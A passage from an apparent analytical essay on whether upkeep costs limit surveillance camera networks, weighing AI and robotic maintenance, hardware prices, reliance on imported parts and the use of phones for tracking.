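A serious objection to the idea that upkeep will limit control is that hardware prices may fall and AI agents and robots may take over maintenance. Huawei's *eSight 20.1 Operation Guide 12* describes software that already groups offline cameras by likely cause so that technicians can find faults faster. AI agents could also watch the screens, write security patches and retrain the models. Replacing the control-room staff with software that cost almost nothing would cut the imaginary city's yearly bill from 18.2 million yuan to 13.2 million.

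Halving the price of cameras would reduce the bill by only 2.5 million yuan, because power, data lines and servicing would cost as much as before. Repair robots would not save much in Jintan, where four people already look after 3,008 devices. The robots would need repairs too, but if each could look after 750 machines, maintaining the robots would add very little.

Supplying replacement parts is harder to automate. No country in 2026 can maintain its cameras and chips with neither outside suppliers nor skilled staff. That would require robots to find and replace broken equipment, and automated factories to make the cameras, the data-centre chips and the machines that manufacture those chips. Mines and power stations would also have to run without people, and AI systems would have to keep all of this secure from intruders.

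China could come closest to maintaining a camera network on its own, because it already makes most of what one needs. Even if Pakistan automated every repair in Lahore, it would still have to wait for parts from China. But a supplier that wants the business has no reason to let the network fail, so dependence on imports matters mainly when the buyer runs out of money or falls out with the supplier.

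A regime can also avoid much of the upkeep by relying on phones, which people buy, charge and replace at their own expense. It would then need street cameras mainly to find people who leave their phones at home. Those people could be anywhere, so it would still need to keep most of the cameras working.
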